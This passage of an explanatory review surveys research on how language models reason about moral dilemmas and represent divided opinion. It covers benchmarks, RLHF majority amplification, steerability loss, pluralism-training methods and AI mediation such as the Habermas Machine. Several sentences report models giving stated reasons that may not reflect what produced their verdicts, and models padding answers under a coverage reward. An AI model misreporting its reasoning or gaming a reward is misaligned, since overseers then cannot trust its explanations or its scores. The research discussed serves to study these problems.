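| Theory | What it asks about an action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the principle behind it? | 65.9 |
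| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Does it produce the most happiness overall? | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Would self-interested people agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 |

On the fifth theory, Scanlonian contractualism, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the action, models scored between 41.3 and 72. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on Kant's and Bentham's theories because academics write about them so much, or because of how developers train models on preferences. A simpler explanation may be that the criteria for virtue ethics are stricter, since each theory has its own 30 scenarios and its own criteria. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of theory. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7.

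### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar thought these results made models look worse than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), they asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. The MoReBench judge then checked how much of each philosopher's list the model's list covered, on 100 scenarios.

| Model | Coverage of the philosophers' criteria by its own list | Score of its ordinary analysis |
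|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |

So a model may be able to list a consideration and still leave it out of its ordinary answer. This matters for the sister because she will probably ask for advice, not a list of marking criteria, and the advice may leave out what she owes her brother.

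However, the comparison changes both the kind of text being judged and the question put to the judge. A list of criteria covers more ground than an analysis because it doesn't have to reach a conclusion. Zhu and Lazar also asked the judge whether the list expressed the same underlying point, which is probably easier to satisfy than the original question. The small models' results support this suspicion. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, covered slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but is very unlikely to reason better about morality. Even weak models seem able to name relevant considerations.

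Zhu and Lazar next took 100 scenarios chosen to favour the philosophers and counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, a ratio of 2.26. But 2,559 of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique criteria than the models (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which criteria were unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44.

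Zhu and Lazar's third test concerned the wording of the philosophers' criteria. They formed 5,181 pairs, each matching a philosopher's criterion with a model-written one that made the same or a similar point, and scored the same answer against both. The same philosopher's criterion could appear in several pairs because 11 models had written lists. Answers met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. The philosophers more often put two demands into one criterion, or required the answer to make the point in a particular way, although their instructions were to limit each criterion to a single aspect.

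Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite every criterion that seemed too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. (This 89 is a different result from the 89% coverage in the first test.)

Such a rise is unsurprising, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. If "explains how the promise limits what she may refuse" becomes "considers the promise", more answers will pass, including some that don't explain that limit. Deciding whether the original criterion was unfairly narrow or usefully demanding takes philosophical judgment, and two language models made most of those decisions here. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished between them.

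Zhu and Lazar make a better point when they say that nobody can interpret a score of 60 or 70 without knowing how people would score. The original study partly answers this. To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios. The analyses meant to be high quality averaged 0.53, and a second set defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. The paper's formula runs from −1 to 1, but its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so 0.53 could mean either 53 or about 77 out of 100. Either way, experts who were trying to write well missed many of the points, so a model's score of 70 doesn't look bad.

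These results are good evidence that models can list most of what a philosopher would consider relevant to a written dilemma. They are much weaker evidence that models weigh those considerations well, and Zhu and Lazar say that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. The results also don't show that models know what matters to people in general. More than four-fifths of the MoReBench experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so a list that covers 89% of their criteria may still leave out what a family in Rabat would mention first.

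### Why approval is weak evidence

Other researchers have asked ordinary people to judge the quality of models' moral reasoning. These studies are often called "moral Turing tests", after Alan Turing's proposal to see whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people rated explanations of why various acts were wrong. They rated the model's explanations higher in quality than those written by people, and the gap was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. The model still failed the Turing test, because participants could often tell which explanations came from a machine.

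In 2025 Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice slightly higher. Similarly, raters in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment preferred GPT-4o to laypeople on four of five questions.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the models' fluent, orderly prose could have influenced their raters. In their second experiment, raters also saw no significant difference between professional philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers may have been no better at these cases, or raters may not notice the qualities that philosophers value.

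Even a perfect judge of quality would not measure pluralism. Suppose a reply defends the sister's refusal and ignores the case against it. Her 60 supporters rate it 6 out of 7 and her 40 critics rate it 4, for an average of 5.2. A second reply explains both views, and everyone rates it 5. The one-sided reply scores higher, although it leaves out the view of 40 of the 100 raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' coverage measure avoids this by counting each group's ratings separately.

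### What produced the verdict

So far, a "reason" has meant a reason that a model states, which may not be what produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is. Language models produce text in order, so if a model writes "acceptable" and then gives a reason, the stated reason can't have caused that verdict. It may still describe what did, or it may just be a plausible defence.

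Whether a model reasons before or after giving its verdict seems to affect which reasons it gives. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's group, MINT Lab, describes a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models relied more on duties when they reasoned before the verdict, and more on consequences when they explained it afterwards. So if the sister asks for a verdict and then the reasons, she may hear about the likely results of lending, even if the model would have talked about her promise had it reasoned first.

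Researchers shouldn't infer a model's verdicts from its stated values either. The same review reports that Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, a questionnaire about moral values and a set of concrete cases. The values the models endorsed explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of the cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it, and researchers can test whether it does by altering the reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. In the loan case, researchers could delete the lines about gambling and let the model finish. If it still sides with the sister every time, those lines probably had little effect on the verdict. Outside researchers often can't run this test on commercial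 models, and Chiu and colleagues note that companies tend to show a generated summary in place of the full reasoning.

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a text. Researchers can average the activations for texts about loyalty, then subtract the average for comparable texts that don't involve it. If the resulting list is **v** and the activations for a new text are **h**, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives **h** · **v**, a rough measure of how strongly the model represents loyalty in that text. *Tracing Moral Foundations* (2026) uses a similar approach to study the categories of moral foundations theory inside models.

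A high value shows that information about loyalty is present in the activations, but the verdict may not depend on it, just as someone may notice that the brother is family and decide that this is irrelevant. The measure may also pick up something that merely accompanies loyalty in the example texts, such as words for relatives.

Researchers can test whether **v** affects the verdict by adding a multiple of it to the activations or by removing that component. If removing it stops family ties from affecting the model's verdicts but leaves its other judgements unchanged, the component probably plays a part in how the model treats family. Adding a large multiple of **v** is less informative, because it can put the model into a state that no ordinary question would produce. These methods require access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on models whose developers publish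 the weights.

Each method can catch errors in the others. Suppose a model's verdict favours the sister, and its written reasoning gives the gambling as the reason. A researcher could remove the gambling from the story, delete it from the written reasoning and suppress the matching component in the activations. If the verdict moves towards "unacceptable" each time, the gambling is probably a real reason for the verdict. If the verdict moves only when the story changes, the gambling does affect it, but the written reasoning may not describe how the model reached it.

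## Getting a model to express more than one view

The models in the preceding sections often gave one verdict where people were divided, and drew on a narrow range of reasons. Developers have tried to broaden their answers in several ways, from adding a line to the prompt to training with a new objective. The effect of post-training on majority opinions helps explain why such measures might be necessary.

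### How training enlarges a majority

The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback combines the reward with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *r*(*y*) be the reward for answer *y*, π<sub>base</sub>(*y*) the probability of that answer before this training, and π(*y*) its probability afterwards. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − (1/β) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π<sub>base</sub>(*y*)).

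The part before the minus sign is the average reward. The rest is the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a larger β makes it weaker. Researchers call β the inverse temperature, but it acts during training, unlike the sampling temperature *T*. The solution is

π(*y*) = π<sub>base</sub>(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)) / Σ<sub>*y′*</sub> π<sub>base</sub>(*y′*) exp(β*r*(*y′*)).

For two answers, this means that training multiplies the starting odds by exp(β × the difference in reward).

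Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that calls the sister's refusal acceptable, and 40 prefer the one that calls it unacceptable. A Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces this split exactly if the first reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 1.5<sup>β</sup>.

| β | Share of "acceptable", from an even start | Share of "acceptable", from a 60–40 start |
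|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% |

So the reward model can represent the disagreement perfectly and the trained model can still hide it. Even β = 1 preserves the split only if the model started out evenly divided. A model that had already learned the 60–40 split from its text would go to 69%, because training counts the majority a second time. (With more than two replies, the reward model may not even favour the majority's choice, since it behaves like a Borda count.)

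### What one-sided training removes

A narrow default is not necessarily a problem if the model can adapt. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat, then switch when the user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore distinguish two effects in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. *Default collapse* is the concentration of a model's answers on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. *Steerability loss* is a decline in the model's ability to take another perspective when told to.

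They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and reviewed by research students. Each question offers two actions, one from each end of a cultural dimension. For example, someone planning a trip can fix the itinerary or leave it open. The six dimensions, from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, are acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence.

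The team trained one copy of each model towards each end of every dimension, for 12 runs per model. They tested the copies on questions left out of training, including every question about work and family. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to imitate the chosen answers. They also trained Llama with a reward model, and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model.

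The first of three measures was how often a model preferred the trained side by default. The second was how often it followed instructions to answer from each side, and a question counted only if the model answered from both sides. The third was how often it could identify which action matched each side, without having to choose that action itself.

| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair described below |
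|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Answers from either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% follows from the design, because the runs train towards both ends of each dimension. The default also collapsed on work and family, which were not in the training data. With DPO, a larger β made steerability fall further. It stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and dropped below 25% at β = 20.

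Some disagreement in the training data did not prevent the collapse. When the team reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of questions, the strongest reward training still produced the majority side by default on 93% of questions, about as often as with unanimous data (92%). With 45% reversed, the figure was 70%. Much of the exaggeration of the majority view was already present in the reward models. Those trained on a 75–25 split favored the majority side on at least 90% of new questions from the trained topics. With a 55–45 split, the typical reward difference was at most 0.01, whereas a perfect fit would give 0.20. Values of β therefore don't transfer between studies. With a reward difference of 0.01, β must be about 400 to produce the 98% that the loan example reaches with a β of 10.

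When a trained model failed to take the other side, it usually also failed to recognise which answer belonged to that side. In a smaller share of failures, the model recognised the answer but did not give it, which looked like refusal. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. This restored steerability and mostly left the default in place, as the last column of the table shows, although the default fell to 35% in one of the 12 runs. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the improvement may have come from a habit carried over from one task to the other.

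Recognition can't be the whole explanation. Before training, Llama answered from either side on 88% of questions but recognised both sides on only 76%. On at least 12% of questions, then, it could answer from either side without recognising both, even though recognition is supposedly the easier task. In an experiment with American political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

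The multiple-choice figures also exaggerate the effect a user would notice. When the Llama models were told to argue against their training in free-form answers, a language model rated those answers 5.12 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The average before training was 6.28. The sister could probably still get such a model to make the case against her, though less strongly.

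These results come from a controlled set-up in which every training signal favored one side of one value. Developers of commercial assistants combine many aims, so the experiments show what this kind of pressure can do but don't measure its effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Adding a target for the mix of views

Weaker training would preserve more variety, but also more of the bad answers that post-training is meant to remove. Dierking and colleagues instead add a second penalty to the objective. The developer specifies a target distribution *q* over perspectives, and training penalises the model's own distribution *p* for departing from it:

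− (1/η) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

where *s* runs over the perspectives and a smaller η makes the target bind more tightly. They prove that the best solution gives each perspective a share proportional to

*p*<sub>RLHF</sub>(*s*)<sup>1−α</sup> *q*(*s*)<sup>α</sup>, with α = β/(β + η),

where *p*<sub>RLHF</sub> is the distribution that ordinary training would produce.

Suppose the target for the loan is 60–40 and the model starts evenly split. With β = 10 and η = 1, it outputs "acceptable" 68% of the time instead of 98%. The share never exceeds 69%, however large β is. The ranking of answers within each perspective stays the same, so the model still favours the better-scoring defences of the sister and the better-scoring criticisms.

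The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to place each answer on a seven-point scale between two perspectives. In two small trials, the distance from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. Training also pushed a different value to one side, as intended. The trials did not test whether training preserved steerability.

This version matches the mix over many questions rather than on each one. A model could meet the target by always siding with the sister in one story and always siding against the lender in another. The targets in the trials also gave no weight to the middle of the scale, where the judge puts answers that take both sides seriously. In one trial, much of the improvement came from the model giving fewer neutral answers, which a developer who wants Overton pluralism would count as a loss.

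### More views in fewer kinds of answer

Ordinary post-training can have a more benign effect. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett took five answers to each question from the small Llama 2 model before and after chat training. On 434 contested questions, the overlap in wording between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but the answers also became about 11 times as long. The original model mostly said yes or no, whereas the chat model much more often presented both sides.

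Lake and colleagues then looked for content that appeared in the original model's answers but not in the chat model's. GPT-4 mostly rated the answers containing such content as unhelpful, which suggests that training had filtered and merged the original answers more than it had suppressed useful ones. That conclusion depends on GPT-4's ratings, which may reflect the same standard of usefulness as the chat model's answers because GPT-4 had been through similar training. The questions included whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, so a missing answer was not always a missing moral view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found low coverage scores for newer models, which shows that a longer answer can still omit a lot.

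These results are compatible with those of Dierking and colleagues because the objective amplifies whatever earns a higher reward. Training will produce more answers that mention both sides if raters like thorough answers, and more that take one side if raters consistently favour it.

### Naming a perspective in the prompt

The easiest way to get another view from a model is a persona prompt, such as "answer as a devout Catholic". It needs no training and works with any model a user can prompt, provided the model is still steerable.

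In the VALUEFLOW study, Kim and colleagues tested how well three open models could predict the most common answers of 22 American groups to survey questions. When the prompt only named the group, the models were right 51% to 57% of the time. When it described how strongly the group seemed to hold various values, they were right 56% to 59% of the time. The gain was largest for Phi-4 on religious groups, where accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but its accuracy fell slightly on regional groups. The researchers estimated each description from 5% of the survey data, so the second prompt also contained more information about the group.

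A good score on this test can hide a stereotype, as an accurate national average can, because a model gets full marks for giving every Catholic the most common Catholic answer. One way to avoid this is to draw a different value profile for each run, as Russo and colleagues did.

A user can also ask for diverse views. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Pluralism* that such instructions did not reliably help the models of the time, which often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. This template presents two sides however many the question has.

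### Listing the values at stake

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built a system that lists considerations instead of giving a verdict. They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the demo of Delphi, the moral-judgement model mentioned earlier, and had GPT-4 write values, rights and duties relevant to each. They trained smaller models on the resulting 218,000 items. Given a new situation, the system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, discards irrelevant and repetitive ones, and labels each of the rest as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context. For "Gambling with my boss", it lists personal enjoyment in favour and professionalism, loyalty and financial well-being against.

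The system can also add the considerations together. If *R*(*v*) is the relevance of consideration *v* and *V*(*v*) is how far it supports the action, the total is Σ *R*(*v*) × *V*(*v*). Suppose the action is refusing, and the system gives the sister's financial security a relevance of 0.9 and a support of 0.8, and her duty to her family a relevance of 0.8 and a support of −0.7. The total would be 0.72 − 0.56 = 0.16, slightly in favour of refusing. A user who sets the relevance of family duty to zero would get 0.72. Anyone can see which value made the difference, which most models don't show. But adding values this way requires a common scale for them, which Berlin rejected.

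Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the items they checked, and people preferred the largest model's lists to GPT-4's own in 58% of comparisons. The relevance scores are less trustworthy. Their correlation with the share of people who found a consideration relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. This is unsurprising, since the model learned from its training data to predict what GPT-4 would mention. Crowdworkers suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time, but they may have left the answer blank because that was easier.

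Several later projects train models on these lists or use them to measure how many human values an answer covers, so a model can score well by matching what GPT-4 produced in 2023.

### Consulting a panel of smaller models

Feng and colleagues leave the main model unchanged and surround it with smaller ones. They trained six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts, from news outlets and from Reddit. When a question arrives, each "community model" writes a comment, and the next step depends on the kind of pluralism wanted:

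- For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all the comments.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and writes a reply from it.
- For a distributional answer, it answers once after reading each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities with weights that reflect the size of each community.

In the last case, suppose three communities make up 40%, 30% and 30% of a population, and the main model gives the answer "acceptable" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 based on their respective comments. The weighted average is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.60.

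This method needs a body of text from every community and several extra models running for each question. The distributional mode also needs access to the main model's probabilities. But a developer can add a neglected group without retraining everything. Adding a model trained on texts about African cultures brought answers about 7% closer to survey results from Nigeria and Kenya.

The Overton version covered up to 50% more of the values on the *Value Kaleidoscope* lists than the best alternative, but ChatGPT's answers still covered only 29% of them. On average, the final answer, a summary of the community models' comments, reflected about half of those comments, and a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

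The method seems to have become less useful for steering. In the survey test by Kim and colleagues, it was right only 39% to 48% of the time, worse than naming the group in the prompt. The reason may be that a newer main model already has more information about American groups than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 can provide. The method has held up better for Overton answers, as the next comparison shows.

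### Rewarding an answer for covering more views

If training amplifies whatever earns a reward, developers can reward a model for covering more than one view. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They started from the *Value Kaleidoscope* data, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five.

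During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer lists its perspectives before summarising them. A separate program matches these with the reference perspectives, using each one at most once. Suppose the loan question has five reference perspectives, and an answer lists four, two of which make the same point about gambling in different words. If three of the four match a reference, coverage is 3/5 and distinctness is 3/4. Coverage is worth up to 1.5 points, distinctness up to 0.3 and correct formatting 0.2. Training then makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their question.

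| | Match with the *Value Kaleidoscope* references (0–100) | Score on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B after coverage training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model beats GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on the kind of data it trained on, and loses narrowly on the outside benchmark, which a language model scored in place of people. It improved on both tests, so it clearly learned something general from training. The rest of its lead on the first test probably comes from familiarity with the references. Fu and colleagues call the references human perspectives, although language models wrote them and people reviewed only the original set.

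The method can also reward padding. When the team removed the points for distinctness, coverage hardly changed, but the answers kept getting longer during training and became more repetitive.

### Turning a value up or down

Naming a value in the prompt doesn't specify how much weight the model should give it. Kim and colleagues asked ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects each of 32 values, rights and duties. A judge model then ranked each answer three times among five texts of known intensity, and the ranks were converted into a score from −10 to 10. They chose ranking because models that scored texts directly disagreed on whether 48% of the texts expressed support or opposition. Ranking reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

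The values expressed by Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a long way in both directions, while those expressed by Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted little, especially when these two were told to reject a value such as benevolence. Across models, hedonism was easy to increase but hard to decrease, and conformity barely changed.

Combining values worked less well. Two similar values added up roughly as requested, but opposed values interfered with each other. With five values at once, the one set to "strongly values" dominated the answer, and a request to reject a value mostly just weakened it. If the sister asked for advice that strongly values family loyalty, slightly values prudence and slightly rejects self-sacrifice, she might get an answer mostly about family loyalty. The scores are also specific to each value, so a text that scores 6 for both loyalty and honesty does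 not necessarily give them equal weight.

### Choosing a method

Asking a strong model for several views may be enough to get an Overton-style answer, judging by GPT-5.4's result on the outside benchmark. Coverage training makes more sense for developers whose model is small or whose users won't think to ask for several views. A mediator who wants to see which consideration is decisive would get more from an explicit list of weighted values than from polished prose.

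If the sister wants help putting a settled view into words, telling the model what she cares about should work better than telling it her nationality or religion. It's safer to name one or two values than five, and to check whether the reply leaves any out.

A researcher who needs a realistic spread of answers can sample value profiles or average over community models, which both work with an existing model, or use stance-distribution matching, which requires retraining it. All three methods need real human answers to check the results against. Feng and colleagues had no human distribution for the moral dilemmas they tested, and treated a 50–50 split as correct for every ambiguous case. By that standard, a model that reproduced the 60–40 split over the loan would be slightly wrong.

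The newest model in these comparisons of methods is GPT-5.4, and most are much older. The leading models of late 2026 may need less help to set out several views, but they could still amplify the majority view if their raters lean one way.

### False balance and harmful views

A system that produces considerations on demand may invent a contrived reason for something that no reasonable person would defend. Sorensen and colleagues raise this objection to their own model and compare it to false balance in news reporting. They tested the model on ten clearly bad and ten clearly good situations, and it offered nothing in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. As they acknowledge, this is limited evidence, because the risk is greater in less extreme cases. The coverage training of Fu and colleagues seems more exposed to this problem, because it had a language model add perspectives until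 each list had five, and some may have been contrived to reach that number.

One reply is that an answer can cover several considerations without treating them as equally strong. An answer about the sister who locks her brother in a cellar could discuss his fear, the risk of injury, the law, the trust between them and the unpaid debt, and conclude that the first four count against her and the debt comes nowhere near justifying what she did. False balance arises when the format requires a case for each side, or when an answer gives the minority view as much space in a 96–4 split as in a 60–40 one. Stating how much support each view has helps with the second problem.

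Harmful views raise a different problem because some have many sincere supporters. Feng and colleagues point out that someone could train a community model on hateful posts and add it to the system like any other. They say whoever runs the system should check for this, which leaves the operator to decide what to allow. In stance-distribution matching, whoever sets the target makes that decision. The theory guarantees that reward pressure alone cannot eliminate a perspective with a positive target share. This protects the view of the 40 people who fault the sister for refusing the loan, but it would equally protect the view of the four who approve of the cellar if a developer copied the poll into the target.

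Developers can also treat understanding a view and promoting it as separate abilities. A model that can't recognise what the cellar's defenders believe can't help a novelist, a mediator or a frightened brother trying to predict what his sister will do. If a model recognises their view but declines to argue for it, it may be doing what its developer wants. Claude Sonnet 4's reluctance to reject benevolence could be an example. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, however, the training that restored recognition also restored compliance with the steering instruction. A developer who wants a model to understand a harmful view without arguing for it on request would have to train that restraint separately.

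## Using models to find agreement among people who disagree

The methods in the previous section help a model express a range of human views, but people who disagree sometimes have to make a decision together. Suppose the brother asks for his next loan from a family fund that he shares with his sister, their parents and an aunt. Three of the five want to refuse and two want to help. A model that reproduced this split would only repeat what they already know. They need a proposal that all five can accept, and it may be one that nobody has suggested yet. The model can't copy it from anyone's answers, so it has to predict what people with these views would accept.

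### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe an AI mediator they trained at Google DeepMind to help groups of about five people find agreement. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

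1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule that near-duplicate candidates can't distort combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
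5. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and selects among them in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

For the family fund, the first winning statement might be that the family should refuse to give the brother cash but offer to pay his rent. The brother might object that this treats him as someone who can't change, and the revised statement might add a date for reconsidering.

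Predicting votes lets the machine compare far more drafts than anyone would want to read. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay about the system, this step did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. It could also treat people unequally. If the reward model misinterprets non-standard English, it will predict the votes of people who write that way wrongly, however fair the voting rule is. The essay suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them.

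### What happened in the experiments

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine did slightly better than motivated amateurs at writing a single statement, but a professional mediator does much more than that. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, they also seemed fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

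In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which the machine left out some critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

People's opinions also moved closer together. The team measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation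 procedure may matter more than whether a person or a model writes the statement.

The team used a numerical representation of the texts to estimate the weight of minority opinions in each set of statements. That weight was 0.29 in the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and rose above that share to 0.36 in the revised statements. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

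Most of the 5,734 participants were volunteers from an online platform. A separate group of 200, representative of the UK population, discussed nine questions in an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine did not check facts, so participants could have liked a statement that was based on a mistake they shared.

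### Objections to aiming for agreement

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to bring people together and then counted convergence as success. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández also objects that the system overemphasises agreement and reduces the participants' role to writing and rating opinions in private. The participants never speak to one another. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

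Philosophers have also questioned the name "Habermas Machine". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, doubts whether a machine that generates consensus produces the right kind of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas himself rejected the association in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and said the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

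Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good answer when the statement does describe the disagreement. The family could all endorse "We disagree about whether he has changed, but we will pay his rent until March" without anyone having to give up a moral judgement. But the training rewards endorsement, and a vague statement such as "Family matters, and so does responsibility" might win it more easily. The follow-up essay acknowledges that large groups could end up with short, bland statements.

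The essay proposes including more people by deliberating in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten and use the machine to find agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. This makes the process easier to inspect, but it could remove minority views. If 30% of the residents hold a view and are seated at random, they will be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table's statement leans towards its majority, the view will hardly appear in the next layer.

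### Newer tests of AI mediation

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise large numbers of opinions. In one part, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. The summaries represented people less well if they thought their own opinion was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When software was used instead to identify opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

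The scores came from a model whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Some people who felt they were in a minority also wrote vaguely, which makes their opinions harder to represent. Still, the direction is the opposite of what Tessler and colleagues found for revised statements. Critiques may explain the difference, because they let people point out what the first draft missed.

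Other studies have tested AI mediators in disputes between individuals. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the novices did and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it also helped people find mutually beneficial deals was only marginally significant. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system prepared people for mediation about as well as human mediators did, based on participants' reports of trust and confidence. It also predicted participants' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

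Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Reading and writing also take time, so *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would include more people, but a person who never reads the other side's critique cannot be persuaded by it.

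### Representing a divided group with several statements

A group that doesn't have to act together can leave its disagreements unresolved. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to turn many people's opinions into a short list of statements that may contradict one another. They prove that if the model does its part perfectly, the list represents every large enough group of people who share a view.

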